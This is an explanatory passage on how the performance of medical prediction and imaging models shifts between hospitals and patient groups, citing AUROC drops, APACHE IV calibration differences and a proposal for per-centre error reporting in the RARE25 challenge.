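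Results can also change between hospitals for reasons unrelated to the disease. The University of Tokyo's program averaged an AUROC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images, but scored 0.771 on a separate development set. A different class ratio cannot explain this drop. Jaspers and colleagues point to differences in imaging conditions and centres. Some training images also had compression marks that the test images lacked.

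Similar problems can arise between groups of patients within one data set. Flores and colleagues examined how well APACHE IV, a widely used severity score, predicted death in hospital. For African American patients, its AUROC was higher than for white patients, but its predicted probabilities were much less well calibrated. At equal death rates, its accuracy was also lower for African American patients throughout the range examined. Flores and colleagues caution that there were too few patients to generalise from this result.

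Leeflang and colleagues advise doctors to rely on studies with a disease rate close to their own, since similar rates often mean similar patients. The RARE25 organisers could also check for differences directly by reporting both error rates for each of the twelve centres. If the centres contributed equally, each would have about 270 images with neoplasia, enough to measure a recall of 90% with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The standard error would be larger if many images came from the same patients.
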